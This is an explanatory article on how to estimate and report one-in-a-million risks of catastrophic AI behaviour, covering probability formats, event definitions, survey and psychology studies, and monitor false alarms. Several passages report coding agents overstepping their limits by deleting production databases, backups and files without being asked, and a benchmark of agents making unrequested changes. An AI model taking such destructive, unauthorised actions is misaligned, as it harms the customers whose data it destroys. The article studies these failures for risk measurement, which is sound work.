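# Estimating and Reporting Very Small Probabilities of Catastrophic AI Behavior

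## What a one-in-a-million failure is, and how to put the question

Estimating the probability of rare AI failures means estimating how often an AI system will do something seriously harmful, when it does so too rarely for ordinary testing to detect. Other fields have the same problem. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), certification in safety-critical engineering quantifies tail risks, the unlikely but severe outcomes that an average success rate would hide.

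The problem is pressing for language models because people use them so much. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in the evaluation but would appear thousands of times a day in deployment.

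A figure for such a risk can come from measurement or from judgment. Measurement means running the system many times and counting failures, or using statistical methods to estimate rates too low to find by counting. Judgment means that a person or another language model estimates the probability from the available information. Most figures need some of both, since even after a large test, someone has to judge whether the test cases resembled real use. Both also need a precise question, because a bigger test or a better expert can't make up for a vague one.

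Suppose a company sells a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and change files on a user's behalf. Customers give it 100 million tasks a year, and in one task out of a million it deletes the customer's backups without being asked. That makes about 100 deletions a year, or two a week. A hundred million tasks a year is modest by current standards. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June. If each user gave it one task a week, that would be 260 million tasks a year. By late September, Codex and a companion product, ChatGPT Work, had over 35 million weekly users between them, according to a Chinese news item, Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

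Agents have already failed in this way. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a software firm that serves car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the firm's production database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. Fortune (2025) covered an earlier case in which a Replit agent deleted production data, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files. These reports prove that the failure rate is above zero, but we can learn little else about the rate from them, because nobody knows how many tasks ran without incident or how many deletions went unreported.

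### Ways of writing a small probability

The same probability can take several forms. A decimal is the probability itself, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a percentage is the decimal times 100. The 1-in-X format uses the reciprocal, so 0.001 becomes "1 in 1,000". For an event with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by ten.

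| Percentage | Decimal | 1 in X | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 (0.010101) | −1.9956 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 (0.001001) | −2.9996 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 (0.000001000001) | −6.0000 |

For rare events, odds and probability are nearly equal. The odds equal the probability multiplied by 1 / (1 − p), which is about 1 + p when p is small. At 1% the odds are therefore about 1% larger than the probability, and at one in a million they are larger by one part in a million. The two differ substantially only when the event is fairly likely: a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 99% means odds of 99. For rare failures, then, someone who confuses "1 in 1,000" with "1 to 1,000" makes a negligible error, and the base-10 log-odds are roughly the number of zeros with a minus sign, or −3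 in this case. Other mistakes matter more. Dropping the percent sign from 0.0001% multiplies the risk by 100, which in the backup example turns 100 deletions a year into 10,000. Bookmakers quote odds against an event, as in "999,999 to 1", and anyone who reads that figure as odds in favor will mistake a very rare failure for a near certainty.

### Fixing the event

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the probability of a rare output as the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. D is the input distribution, which covers the possible prompts or tasks and their frequencies. M is the system. C is a yes-or-no test that returns 1 when the output has the specified property. Changing any of the three changes the probability. C was easy to specify in their experiments, which tested whether a small model would output one particular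 token, but it is harder to specify for an agent with access to someone's servers.

The PocketOS case shows why the definition of the event matters. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The firm was in trouble for 30 hours. But its infrastructure provider, Railway, kept separate disaster backups offsite and restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane. This case counts if the event is "the agent deletes backups" but not if it is "the customer permanently loses data", so two careful people could report different rates from the same logs.

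The word "unasked" is ambiguous too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and left behind unrequested test and drafting scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Those are the worst figures in the study, and a stray script is a nuisance at most. But 79% is almost six orders of magnitude higher than one in a million. If one respondent is thinking of any unrequested action and another of destroyed backups, their answers could differ by that much even if they agree about how agents behave.

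The same outputs can give very different failure rates depending on how failure is defined. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly gave the same prompts to the same models, a method modeled on stress tests in electronics. The main comparison used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, which gave 9,000 responses per model. Another language model labeled each response. The strict definition counted only harmful responses as failures. The medium definition added non-refusals, which are responses that never explicitly decline a harmful request, and the broad definition added gibberish. For two of the four models, the failures per 100,000 responses were as follows.

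| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Medium | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Broad | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma's failure rate is higher than GPT-OSS's under every definition, by a factor that ranges from 2.5 to 11. About 14% of Gemma's responses were non-refusals and none were gibberish, so its rate jumps at the medium definition and doesn't change at the broadest. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of responses, so its rate more than quadruples at the broadest definition. The right definition depends on the use. Someone worried about dangerous instructions wants the strict one. They might object to the medium one because the judge was instructed to mark even a safe or academic treatment of a harmful request as a non-refusal if it contained no explicit refusal.

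These figures describe prompts chosen for their risk, so multiplying them by a product's total query volume would badly overstate its failures. Broadwater accordingly calls such estimates conditional on the operational profile tested. The study credits deeper sampling with exposing the difference between the two models, whose benchmark scores were nearly equal (0.978 and 0.989) with three samples per prompt, but this cannot be the whole explanation. More samples make an average steadier without shifting its expected value, and under the paper's own scoring (1 for a safe response, one half for a non-refusal, 0 for the rest), the labels from the deep run would give Gemma a score of about 0.88. Some other difference in how the two phases scored responses probably contributed.

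A few wrong labels from the judge matter little when several percent of tasks fail, but when only one in a million fails, false alarms can far outnumber real failures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 would raise about 100,000 false alarms over 100 million tasks, compared with 100 real deletions. For very rare events, it helps to choose a definition that someone can check against records, such as a storage log showing that a backup is gone.

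M must be specified as carefully as C. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that the same models behave very differently in different agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools. In the PocketOS case, Railway's chief executive said that the agent held an access token with full permissions and called an old interface that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions. Railway has since added the delay, so the same call by the same model would do less damage today. A failure rate therefore describes a model together with its framework, permissions and surroundings. It also depends on sampling settings. In Broadwater's data, counting every kind of failure, the failure probability of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

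### Inputs, exposure units and the period

Suppose the coding agent deletes backups only when it meets a credential mismatch, mismatches occur in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and the agent deletes backups in 1 of every 100 mismatches. Its failure rate is then one in a million. Now a large hosting provider changes its login system, and mismatches start to occur in 1 task in 100. The agent has not changed, but its failure rate has risen to 1 in 10,000, which means 10,000 deletions a year. The worry behind Wu and Hilton's work is that inputs that are very rare in one distribution can become common in another, especially when an adversary picks them, as happens with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A question about a failure rate should therefore specify whose tasks it covers, whether attackers are among the users, and that it concerns the average risk over those tasks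 rather than the risk from the single worst query.

The question also needs an exposure unit, the thing over which the rate is counted. For an agent, this could be a response, a task, a customer's whole deployment or a year. If a task takes 50 model responses, a rate of one in a million per task is roughly one in 50 million per response, so a respondent who confuses the two units will be off by a factor of 50. Users make a poor unit because one user's exposure can be many times another's. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week.

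Tasks are a better unit, though they change too. Johnston and colleagues also report that the share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first months of 2026. An agent has more chances to go wrong in a longer task, so a per-task rate measured in January may well be too low by December, even if the agent hasn't changed.

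The period matters mainly because volume changes so fast. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If tasks grew fivefold and the failure rate stayed constant, 100 deletions a year would become 500. So anyone who answers "how many deletions will there be next year?" is forecasting both usage and the failure rate, and a reader cannot separate the two. Asking for a rate at a stated volume avoids this. The question should also specify the model version, or say that it covers whatever versions the company releases during the period.

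### From one task to many

Let p be the failure rate per task and n the number of tasks. One task passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, these probabilities multiply, and all n tasks pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^n

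With p at one in a million, a customer who runs 1,000 tasks a year faces a risk of just under 1 in 1,000. The formula gives almost exactly n × p as long as n × p is well below 1. Beyond that, the probability is noticeably lower than n × p. Over a million tasks, n × p is 100%, but the probability of at least one deletion is 63%. Over 100 million tasks, the probability of no deletions in the year is about 4 in 10^44.

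The formula can also convert a yearly probability into a rate per task. If an expert puts the chance of at least one deletion in the year's 100 million tasks at 10%, the matching rate per task is 1 − 0.9^(1/n), or about 1 in 950 million. That is nearly a thousand times lower than "one in a million per task", even though "ten percent this year" may sound far more alarming.

The expected number of failures is n × p. Broadwater also lists independence as an assumption of this formula, but the formula holds without it, because expected values add up whether or not the events are linked. The chance of at least one failure and the spread around the average do depend on independence.

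Real failures tend to cluster. Suppose the credential mismatches all come from 1 customer in 10,000, whose setup produces a mismatch in every task. With 100,000 customers running 1,000 tasks each, ten customers have the faulty setup, and each of them can expect ten deletions. The expected total is still 100, but a customer picked at random now has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being affected, where the formula gave 1 in 1,000. When some customers have a persistently higher risk than others, the formula overstates how many customers will be affected and understates how many deletions each of them will suffer. (In practice, a customer would presumably drop the agent after the first deletion, and the total would fall towards ten.) The formula is accurate when each task is drawn independently from the whole population.

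Some evidence suggests that failures cluster by task. *DeployBench* (2026) tested five models on setting up the software behind research papers, and all five failed on 19 of the tasks. Those tasks combined an average of 3.5 failure patterns, compared with 2.6 for the 31 tasks that only some models completed. These failures show a lack of competence rather than destructive behavior, but it would be surprising if deletions were spread much more evenly across tasks. Shared infrastructure can also link failures, because a faulty update reaches every customer at about the same time.

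### Failure rate and credence

So far, "one in a million" has meant a failure rate, the long-run share of tasks in which the agent deletes backups. It can also mean a credence, which is a degree of belief in some claim. Failure rates and credences require different evidence and different precautions.

Suppose customers use two agents, each for 10 million database migrations a year. The first is known to delete backups in one migration out of a million, so it causes about 10 deletions a year. The second has never deleted a backup, but its developer gives a credence of one in a million that it picked up a disposition in training to do so in 60% of migrations. The second agent will almost certainly cause no deletions, but if it has the disposition, it will cause 6 million a year unless someone stops it.

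Ten clean test migrations provide almost no evidence about the first agent, but they are strong evidence that the second lacks the disposition, since an agent with it would get through all ten only about once in 10,000 such tests. This holds only if the testers thought to try migrations and the agent behaves the same under test as in use.

A credence can also be about a failure rate, and then a single figure may hide most of what the respondent thinks. Someone might be 99% confident that the agent's rate is one in 10 million and give the remaining 1% to a rate of one in 10,000. The probability that the next task fails is the average of the two rates weighted by those credences, or about 1.1 in a million. About nine tenths of that comes from the rate they consider very unlikely. A reader told only "about one in a million" would expect around 100 deletions a year, while the respondent thinks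 there will almost certainly be around 10, with a 1% chance of around 10,000.

### A question fit to ask

For the coding agent, it makes sense to ask separately for the failure rate and for a credence about that rate, using the same definitions for both. The wording below counts a deletion even if someone later reverses it, because recovery depends more on the hosting provider than on the agent. It excludes deliberate provocation, which deserves its own question.

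> The agent is version 3.1, running in the company's own framework with default permissions. Neither will change during the next twelve months. In that time, customers will give the agent 100 million tasks, of the same kinds and in the same proportions as last month. A task starts with a user's instruction and ends when the agent reports back or stops. Tasks in which the user is trying to provoke a deletion are excluded. A task is a failure if the agent deletes or overwrites at least one backup of the customer's data without anyone having told it to or approved it. A general instruction such as "clean up the storage" is not approval. The task is still a failure if someone restores the backup later. (a) What is your best estimate of the share of tasks that will be failures? (b) What is the probability that the share will be higher than one in a million?

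## Answering in percentages, decimals or "1 in X"

The form of the answer box can change a respondent's estimate by orders of magnitude, even when the respondent understands the question about the coding agent. The clearest example comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The survey asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions.

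When answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the graduates' median was 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

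The first figure fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, nearly six orders of magnitude each. In the coding-agent example, a gap of that size would be the difference between 5 million deletions a year and about seven. But the ratio between the two answers hardly changed. AI accounted for two fifths of the median extinction risk in percentages and half of it in the 1-in-X format. Comparing medians of separate questions is crude, but the same pattern appears in better-controlled experiments, where people keep the order and rough spacing of risks while the absolute level shifts with the response scale.

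The whole drop can't be credited to the 1-in-X format, because the follow-up differed in other ways. Respondents had already answered once in percentages, and before answering again they saw ten reference events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer for extinction, 1 in 15 million, was just below the last of these. Respondents may have anchored on the rare examples, meaning that they started from a number in front of them and adjusted too little, or the examples may have helped them by giving a sense of how rare "one in a million" is. We can't tell from the survey how much of the drop came from anchoring, from a better sense of scale or from the format itself.

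A clean replication would vary format and reference events separately. Researchers would randomly assign new respondents to answer in percentages or 1-in-X, and within each format show them no reference events, mostly rare ones, or mostly common ones such as rolling a five with a die. Respondents would see the events in the format they would answer in, so lightning would appear as "1 in 300,000" to some and "0.0003%" to others. If people who answered in 1-in-X without reference events still gave values of X in the millions, the format would be responsible. If they answered closer to 1 in 20, the reference events would be the more likely cause. The questionnaire should also include some rare events with known frequencies, because nobody knows the true probability of extinction and researchers couldn't tell from that question alone which format produces more accurate answers.

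### Scales with more room for small values

Experiments on psychiatric risk assessment come closer to isolating the effect of the response scale. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, gave people short descriptions of imaginary mental patients and asked for the probability that each would harm someone within three years. The descriptions combined eight features, such as past assaults, frequent anger and delusions. Respondents also decided whether to call each patient dangerous and whether to force treatment on a patient who refused it.

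Some respondents marked their answers on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Others used a scale that began with "less than 1 chance in 1,000", then offered 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, continued in steps of five percentage points to 40%, and ended with "greater than 40%". In the first study, 191 people, mostly students, each judged 32 patients. In the second, 137 forensic clinicians with a median of 12 years in practice each judged eight of the same patients.

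| Respondents and scale | Mean probability of harm | Average position on the scale | Patients called dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 0 to 100% | 44% | 44% of the way up | 37% |
| Students, small values | 12% | 40% of the way up | 31% |
| Clinicians, 0 to 100% | 41% | 41% of the way up | 33% |
| Clinicians, small values | 19% | 51% of the way up | 33% |

The positions, calculated from the counts that Slovic and Monahan print for each option, suggest that students marked a spot a little below the middle of whichever scale they had, and that the number printed there determined whether the answer was 44% or 12%. The point at which a typical respondent switched from "not dangerous" to "dangerous" also moved with the scale, from 60% to 20%, but it was about three fifths of the way up both scales. Slovic and Monahan conclude that respondents treated the options as ranks, and that the numbers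 had meaning only relative to one another.

The clinicians resisted the scale's influence somewhat, choosing higher options on the small-value scale than the students did. But to keep their mean near 41%, they would have had to choose its top two options almost every time. Their yes-or-no judgments were steadier than their probabilities, and they called a third of the patients dangerous on either scale. They also ranked the patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of means. But one patient's mean probability was 52% on the first scale and 27% on the second, a difference that could easily matter to a court.

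Slovic and Monahan computed the means by counting the two lowest options as zero and "greater than 40%" as 70%, but neither choice explains much of the difference. Only about 3% of the students' answers on the small-value scale fell in the top option, so counting those as 100% would raise the mean by about one percentage point. On the ordinary scale, nearly half of the students' answers were 50% or higher, a range that the top option on the small-value scale also covered.

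A fairer objection is that the second scale not only added small values but also combined everything above 40% into one option, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Either way, the respondents took a cue from the list. Schwarz et al. use a question about daily television viewing to explain how this might work. Some people get a scale running from "up to half an hour" to "two and a half hours and more", and others get one that starts where the first ends. Respondents assume the options reflect how much people in the population watch, and place themselves accordingly. On the first scale, someone who watches an average two hours a day is near the top and concludes that they watch more than most people. By the same logic, a scale with five options below 10% suggests to respondents that whoever wrote the question expects small answers.

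Slovic and Monahan considered whether clinicians might do better with real patients, but suspected that real patients are harder to judge than tidy descriptions of them. They also recommended trying instruction in judging probabilities, or asking how many of 100 similar patients would be violent. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) tested these ideas in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*. They mailed questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 back. The clinicians read summaries of actual hospital cases and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Those whose response scale had finer gradations among small values again gave lower probabilities. Neither the instruction nor the frequency wording eliminated the effect.

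Clinicians also gave lower average likelihoods on frequency scales than on probability scales, but at any given likelihood they rated the patient as a higher risk if the figure had come from a frequency scale. *Communicating Violence Risk* recounts a similar effect on readers, in which clinicians were more inclined to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100" than "20% likely". The response rate was only 28%, so it is risky to generalize from the absolute figures to all forensic clinicians, but this is less of a problem when comparing scales.

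These effects, a factor of two to four, are large by the standards of survey research but far smaller than the factor of 750,000 in the extinction survey. Part of the reason may be that the scales left less room for answers to differ. A mean can't fall by six orders of magnitude on a scale whose lowest labeled value is 1 in 1,000, whereas the X in "1 in X" has no upper limit. The clinicians also had details about each patient to base their estimates on, and most members of the public have nothing comparable for human extinction. Estimating rare AI failures probably falls somewhere between these cases. An engineer who has read thousands of agent transcripts knows something about deletions, but not much about those as rare as one in a million.

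### Estimating a proportion in plain sight

In the clinical studies, nobody knew the correct answer. Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson avoided this problem in *What Very Small Numbers Mean* by asking people to estimate something they could see. In the first experiment, 80 psychology students each did 150 trials after some practice. Each trial showed 50,000 dots scattered over a computer screen, nearly all black and a few white. The white dots stayed on the screen for two seconds, long enough to see but not to count. Students estimated the proportion of white dots, which varied at random between 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) and 0.01 (1 in 100). In half the design they answered with a decimal between 0 and 1, and in the other half with a whole number to complete "1 in ___".

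Cohen and colleagues found that a power function described each student's answers best. On logarithmic scales it is a straight line:

log(estimate) = a + b × log(true proportion)

The logarithms are in base 10, a is the intercept and b is the slope. If b equals 1, the student is off by the same factor at every proportion. If b is below 1, the answers are too close together, so a hundredfold difference on the screen becomes a smaller difference on paper. If b is above 1, they are too far apart.

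The two formats gave clearly different lines. When the figures for men and women are averaged, a was about 1.32 and b about 1.17 for decimals, compared with about −0.41 and 0.63 for 1-in-X answers. A screen with 50 white dots among the 50,000 has a true proportion of 0.001, whose logarithm is −3. The 1-in-X line then gives −0.41 + 0.625 × (−3), or about −2.28 (using the slope to three decimals). The estimate is therefore 10^−2.28, which is roughly 0.0052, or 1 in 190. The table repeats this calculation for the ends and the middle of the tested range.

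| True proportion | Typical answer in decimals | Typical answer in 1-in-X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00043 (1 in 2,400) | 1 in 810 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0063 (1 in 160) | 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.095 (1 in 11) | 1 in 46 |

All six answers are too high, by factors of about 2 to 12. When the true proportion changes by a factor of 100, the 1-in-X answers change by a factor of about 18 and the decimal answers by a factor of about 220. The 1-in-X answers were therefore closer to the truth for the more common proportions, and the decimal answers were closer for the rarest ones.

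For rare events, the 1-in-X format produced estimates about three times as high as decimals did. In the extinction survey, the 1-in-X answers were far lower than the percentages. The tasks differ in so many ways that one result doesn't refute the other, but together they count against a simple rule that "1 in X" lowers answers. The rare reference events may well explain much of the difference in the survey.

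The exact values in the table are not very reliable. For a true proportion of 0.001, the fitted line for men answering in decimals gives about 1 in 600 and the line for women gives about 1 in 42. Cohen and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on either slopes or intercepts, so this fourteenfold gap is probably mostly noise. The direction of the error is better supported, because it appeared again in a second experiment, in which students received a number and added white dots to a black screen until the proportion looked right. If students in the first experiment had answered too high only because white dots look more numerous than they are, students in the second should have added too few. Instead they added too many. On the average lines, both "0.001" and "1 in 1,000" led to about 1.6 or 1.7 white dots per thousand. Cohen and colleagues call this a response bias against very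 low proportions, meaning that people avoid the bottom of the range whether they answer in numbers or in dots.

The bias got worse when small proportions appeared alongside large ones. A third experiment used only the proportions 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2, and varied the total number of dots. For 0.002, the average answer was about 0.05 in either format, which is 25 times too high. The number of dots made little difference at the low proportions, so people were responding to the share rather than the raw count. The effect of mixing small and large proportions suggests some caution about putting one-in-a-million questions in the same questionnaire as questions about likely events.

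The fitted lines do not hold outside the range that the students saw, so they can't be used as a correction table there. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the men's line for decimals, which turns a true proportion of 0.5 into an impossible estimate of 3.519. The error is harder to notice when the lines are extended to smaller numbers. Run backwards, the average 1-in-X line would convert an answer of "1 in a million" into a true rate of about 1 in 900 million, and nothing in the experiment supports that conversion. Cohen and colleagues explain the shape of the curves by proposing that people judging common proportions can use 1.0 as an upper reference point, which makes their estimates more accurate, but that 1.0 is too far from a proportion of 0.001 to help. They predict that a nearer reference point would improve accuracy. If that is right, the reference events in the extinction survey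 may have helped respondents as well as being a confound.

### Converting between formats

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the most directly relevant to practice. They dropped the dots and asked 112 students to rewrite decimals as 1-in-X or the reverse, using the same range of values. They excluded 27 students who had not finished, had used only a handful of different answers or showed no pattern. Of the remaining 85, only 15 tried to do the arithmetic, and even they were sometimes wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The other 70 reversed the order, so that the larger of two proportions came out as the smaller.

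They did this by copying digits. Shown 0.0074, such a student would answer "1 in 7,400" instead of about 1 in 135. Shown "1 in 200", they might answer 0.02 instead of 0.005. The rule probably comes from cases where it works, such as 0.01, which is 1 in 100, and 0.001, which is 1 in 1,000. It fails between powers of ten. It turns 0.0012 into "1 in 1,200", which makes 0.0012 look about six times as likely as 0.0074 when it is about a sixth as likely. Some students also shifted the decimal point from one trial to the next.

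Engineers and forecasters presumably make this mistake less often than first-year students, but they also work with longer strings of zeros. Suppose an expert believes that the coding agent's failure rate is 0.000004, and the form asks for the rate as "1 in X". The correct entry is 1 in 250,000, which means 400 deletions in 100 million tasks. Copying the 4 gives 1 in 4 million, which means 25 deletions. Both entries look reasonable for a rare failure, so a reviewer would have no reason to query the second.

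Reversal could also have distorted the extinction survey. A respondent who takes a bigger X to mean a bigger risk would enter a huge number to express alarm. The medians show no sign of this, since they put extinction from AI as less likely than extinction from all causes, which include AI. But a minority of respondents could still have reversed the scale without changing that order. An easy check would be to look for individual respondents who gave a smaller X for AI than for all causes.

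### The case for frequencies

Many psychologists would nevertheless advise asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. The best-known argument for this comes from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's (1995) study of Bayesian reasoning, the revision of a probability in light of new evidence. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, people reasoned accurately when given relative frequencies and failed when given decimals. On this view, the human mind is suited to frequencies, and much of the apparent irrationality in earlier experiments came from the format of the numbers.

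The benefit is easy to see in an example. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the coding agent's one-in-a-million deletions and, like the judge in the first section, wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. If it flags a task, how likely is it that the agent deleted a backup? With probabilities one needs Bayes' rule:

(0.000001 × 0.9) / (0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0009

Stating the problem in frequencies makes the answer easy to work out. Among 100 million tasks there are 100 deletions, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 100,000 harmless tasks. So 90 of the roughly 100,090 flags, or fewer than 1 in 1,000, are for actual deletions.

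In this problem, somebody else supplied the one-in-a-million rate, and the frequency format helped people combine it with the other two inputs. A person asked to estimate the agent's failure rate must produce the small number from experience and argument. The evidence so far suggests that frequencies help with the first task but not the second. With the frequency wording, the clinicians' answers still depended on the response scale, perhaps as much as before. In the dot experiment, people still overestimated when they used the 1-in-X format, even though it is a relative frequency.

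*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of probability judgments in Scotland, compared answers given as frequencies, as percentage chances, and as ratings of certainty from 0 to 100. The frequency format gave lower average estimates and more variation between people. When answering in frequencies, 54% of the end users took "likely" to mean 50% or less, compared with 16% and 18% in the other two formats. Just over half of the professional forecasters also read it that way when they answered in frequencies.

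The most favorable evidence for frequencies as an answer format comes from an experiment by Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), part of Haase's 2016 dissertation, *Measurement in Research on Perceptions of Probability and Risk*. In the experiment, 373 students learned how often fictitious medicines caused side effects. Each student read aloud a rapid sequence of 100 cases about a medicine, and later saw a picture of 100 colored elements. They then stated the probability of a side effect in one of five formats: seven verbal categories from "almost zero" to "almost certain", an 11-point scale, a mark on a line, a percentage, or "___ out of ___ cases".

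The two numeric formats, "out of" answers and percentages, generally did best. After the sequence of cases, the typical student's answers correlated with the true probabilities at 0.98 for "out of" answers and 0.96 for percentages, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 for the other formats. The typical error was about 7 percentage points for "out of" answers, 9 for percentages and 17 for marks on a line. With the picture in front of them, students could count, and their errors were about one point or less in the numeric formats but almost eight points on the line.

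Students who answered on the verbal scale rated risks relative to the range of probabilities they had seen. One group had seen only probabilities from 2% to 20%, and another only probabilities from 42% to 60%. After the sequences, the first group rated a 20% risk at 4.05 out of 7 on average, and the second rated a 42% risk at 3.84. Students who answered in percentages gave mean estimates of 23% and 42% for the same two risks. Haase and colleagues cite research in which a verbal scale predicted people's vaccination decisions better than a numeric scale did, but a verbal answer such as "very small" can't be multiplied by 100 million tasks.

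A serious limitation of the experiment for questions about rare AI failures is that the lowest true probability was 2%. Its measure of error, in percentage points, is also unsuited to smaller probabilities. An answer of 0.1% for a one-in-a-million event would count as almost perfect, even though it is a thousand times too high. The students had also just seen the frequencies they were estimating. In follow-up experiments in the same dissertation, Haase made the information much harder to take in. Percentages then no longer tracked the true probabilities better than the verbal scale did, presumably because a finer scale only helps people report what they already know.

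The "out of" format also had a practical drawback, because filling in two blanks gives people more chances to make a mistake. The researchers excluded eight people, roughly one in ten of those who used the format, for meaningless answers such as "80 out of 20 cases".

### Choosing the answer format

The label "frequency format" covers forms that behave differently. In "1 in X", a larger entry means a smaller risk, which invites reversal. In "___ out of ___", respondents choose both numbers and sometimes produce nonsense. Fixing the denominator, as in "___ out of 100 million tasks", avoids both problems, because there is one blank and a larger entry always means a larger risk. It also matches the kind of frequency that made the monitoring example easy. No experiment discussed here tried a fixed denominator of that size, so the case for it rests on the errors it rules out and not on proven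 accuracy. For the coding agent's failure rate, the answer form could look like this:

> Out of 100 million tasks, in how many will the agent delete or overwrite a backup without approval? Your answer can be any number from 0 to 100 million, including decimals. For example, 0.5 means one such task in 200 million.
>
> Your answer: 400
>
> This equals 0.0004%, or 1 in 250,000 tasks. Is that what you mean?

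The last line matters more than the choice of format. Software should do every conversion and display the result, so that respondents can notice a misplaced zero in whichever form they understand best. Repeating the entry would help less. The students in the dot experiment had to confirm every answer, but the screen showed only the number they had just typed.

The denominator is still a cue. A form that mentions 100 million tasks may encourage small answers, just as a form with steps of ten percentage points encourages large ones. No format is neutral, but some are plainly unsuitable. A list of whole percentages forces a person who believes in a rate of one in a million to choose between zero and a figure 10,000 times too high. A scale that magnifies the region below 1%, like the number line in *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses*, makes room for smaller answers, but the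 clinical studies suggest that the added room will itself pull answers down. An open box at least avoids giving respondents a row of options with a middle one that feels safe to choose.

Percentages still work well for a credence that could lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. One example is part (b) of the question about the coding agent, the probability that the failure rate exceeds one in a million. Using a percentage there and a count in part (a) also makes the two harder to confuse.

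Everyone whose answers will be compared should use the same format, with the same reference events or none. Cohen and colleagues warn against comparing magnitudes across formats, though they think the ranking of the answers may hold. A company that asked its engineers for percentages in January and for 1-in-X in June could not treat a fall in the estimates as evidence of improved safety. If a decision depends on the absolute level of the estimates, it is worth randomly assigning half the respondents to each of two formats and publishing both medians. If the medians differ by a factor of two, the format matters little compared with the other uncertainties about a rare failure. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, the respondents have no stable estimate, and neither median should be treated as one in a risk calculation.

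## Answering in odds, log-odds and on logarithmic scales

On a ten-centimeter line running from 0 to 100%, a risk of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of a millimeter from the left end. A risk of 1 in a million is a thousand times closer, so nobody could mark the two separately. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same length. If the line runs from 1 in 100 million to certainty, it covers eight factors of ten at 12.5 millimeters each, so 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million are nearly four centimeters apart.

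A logarithmic scale has no zero, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Someone who wants to answer "never" has to give the lowest value on the scale, which the designer must set. A log-odds scale also spreads out probabilities near one, so a credence of 99.9999% is as far above even odds as one in a million is below them. The extra resolution near one is irrelevant to the coding agent's failure rate but useful for credences, since an engineer may be almost sure of some claim about the agent.

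### Evidence that adds

The theoretical case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

The monitor from the earlier example catches 90% of backup deletions and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. Before any flag, the base-10 log-odds that a task deleted a backup are −6. A flag is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 times as probable after a deletion as after a harmless task, and the logarithm of 900 is 2.95. After a flag, the log-odds are therefore −6 + 2.95 = −3.05, or odds of about 0.0009, which matches the earlier calculation.

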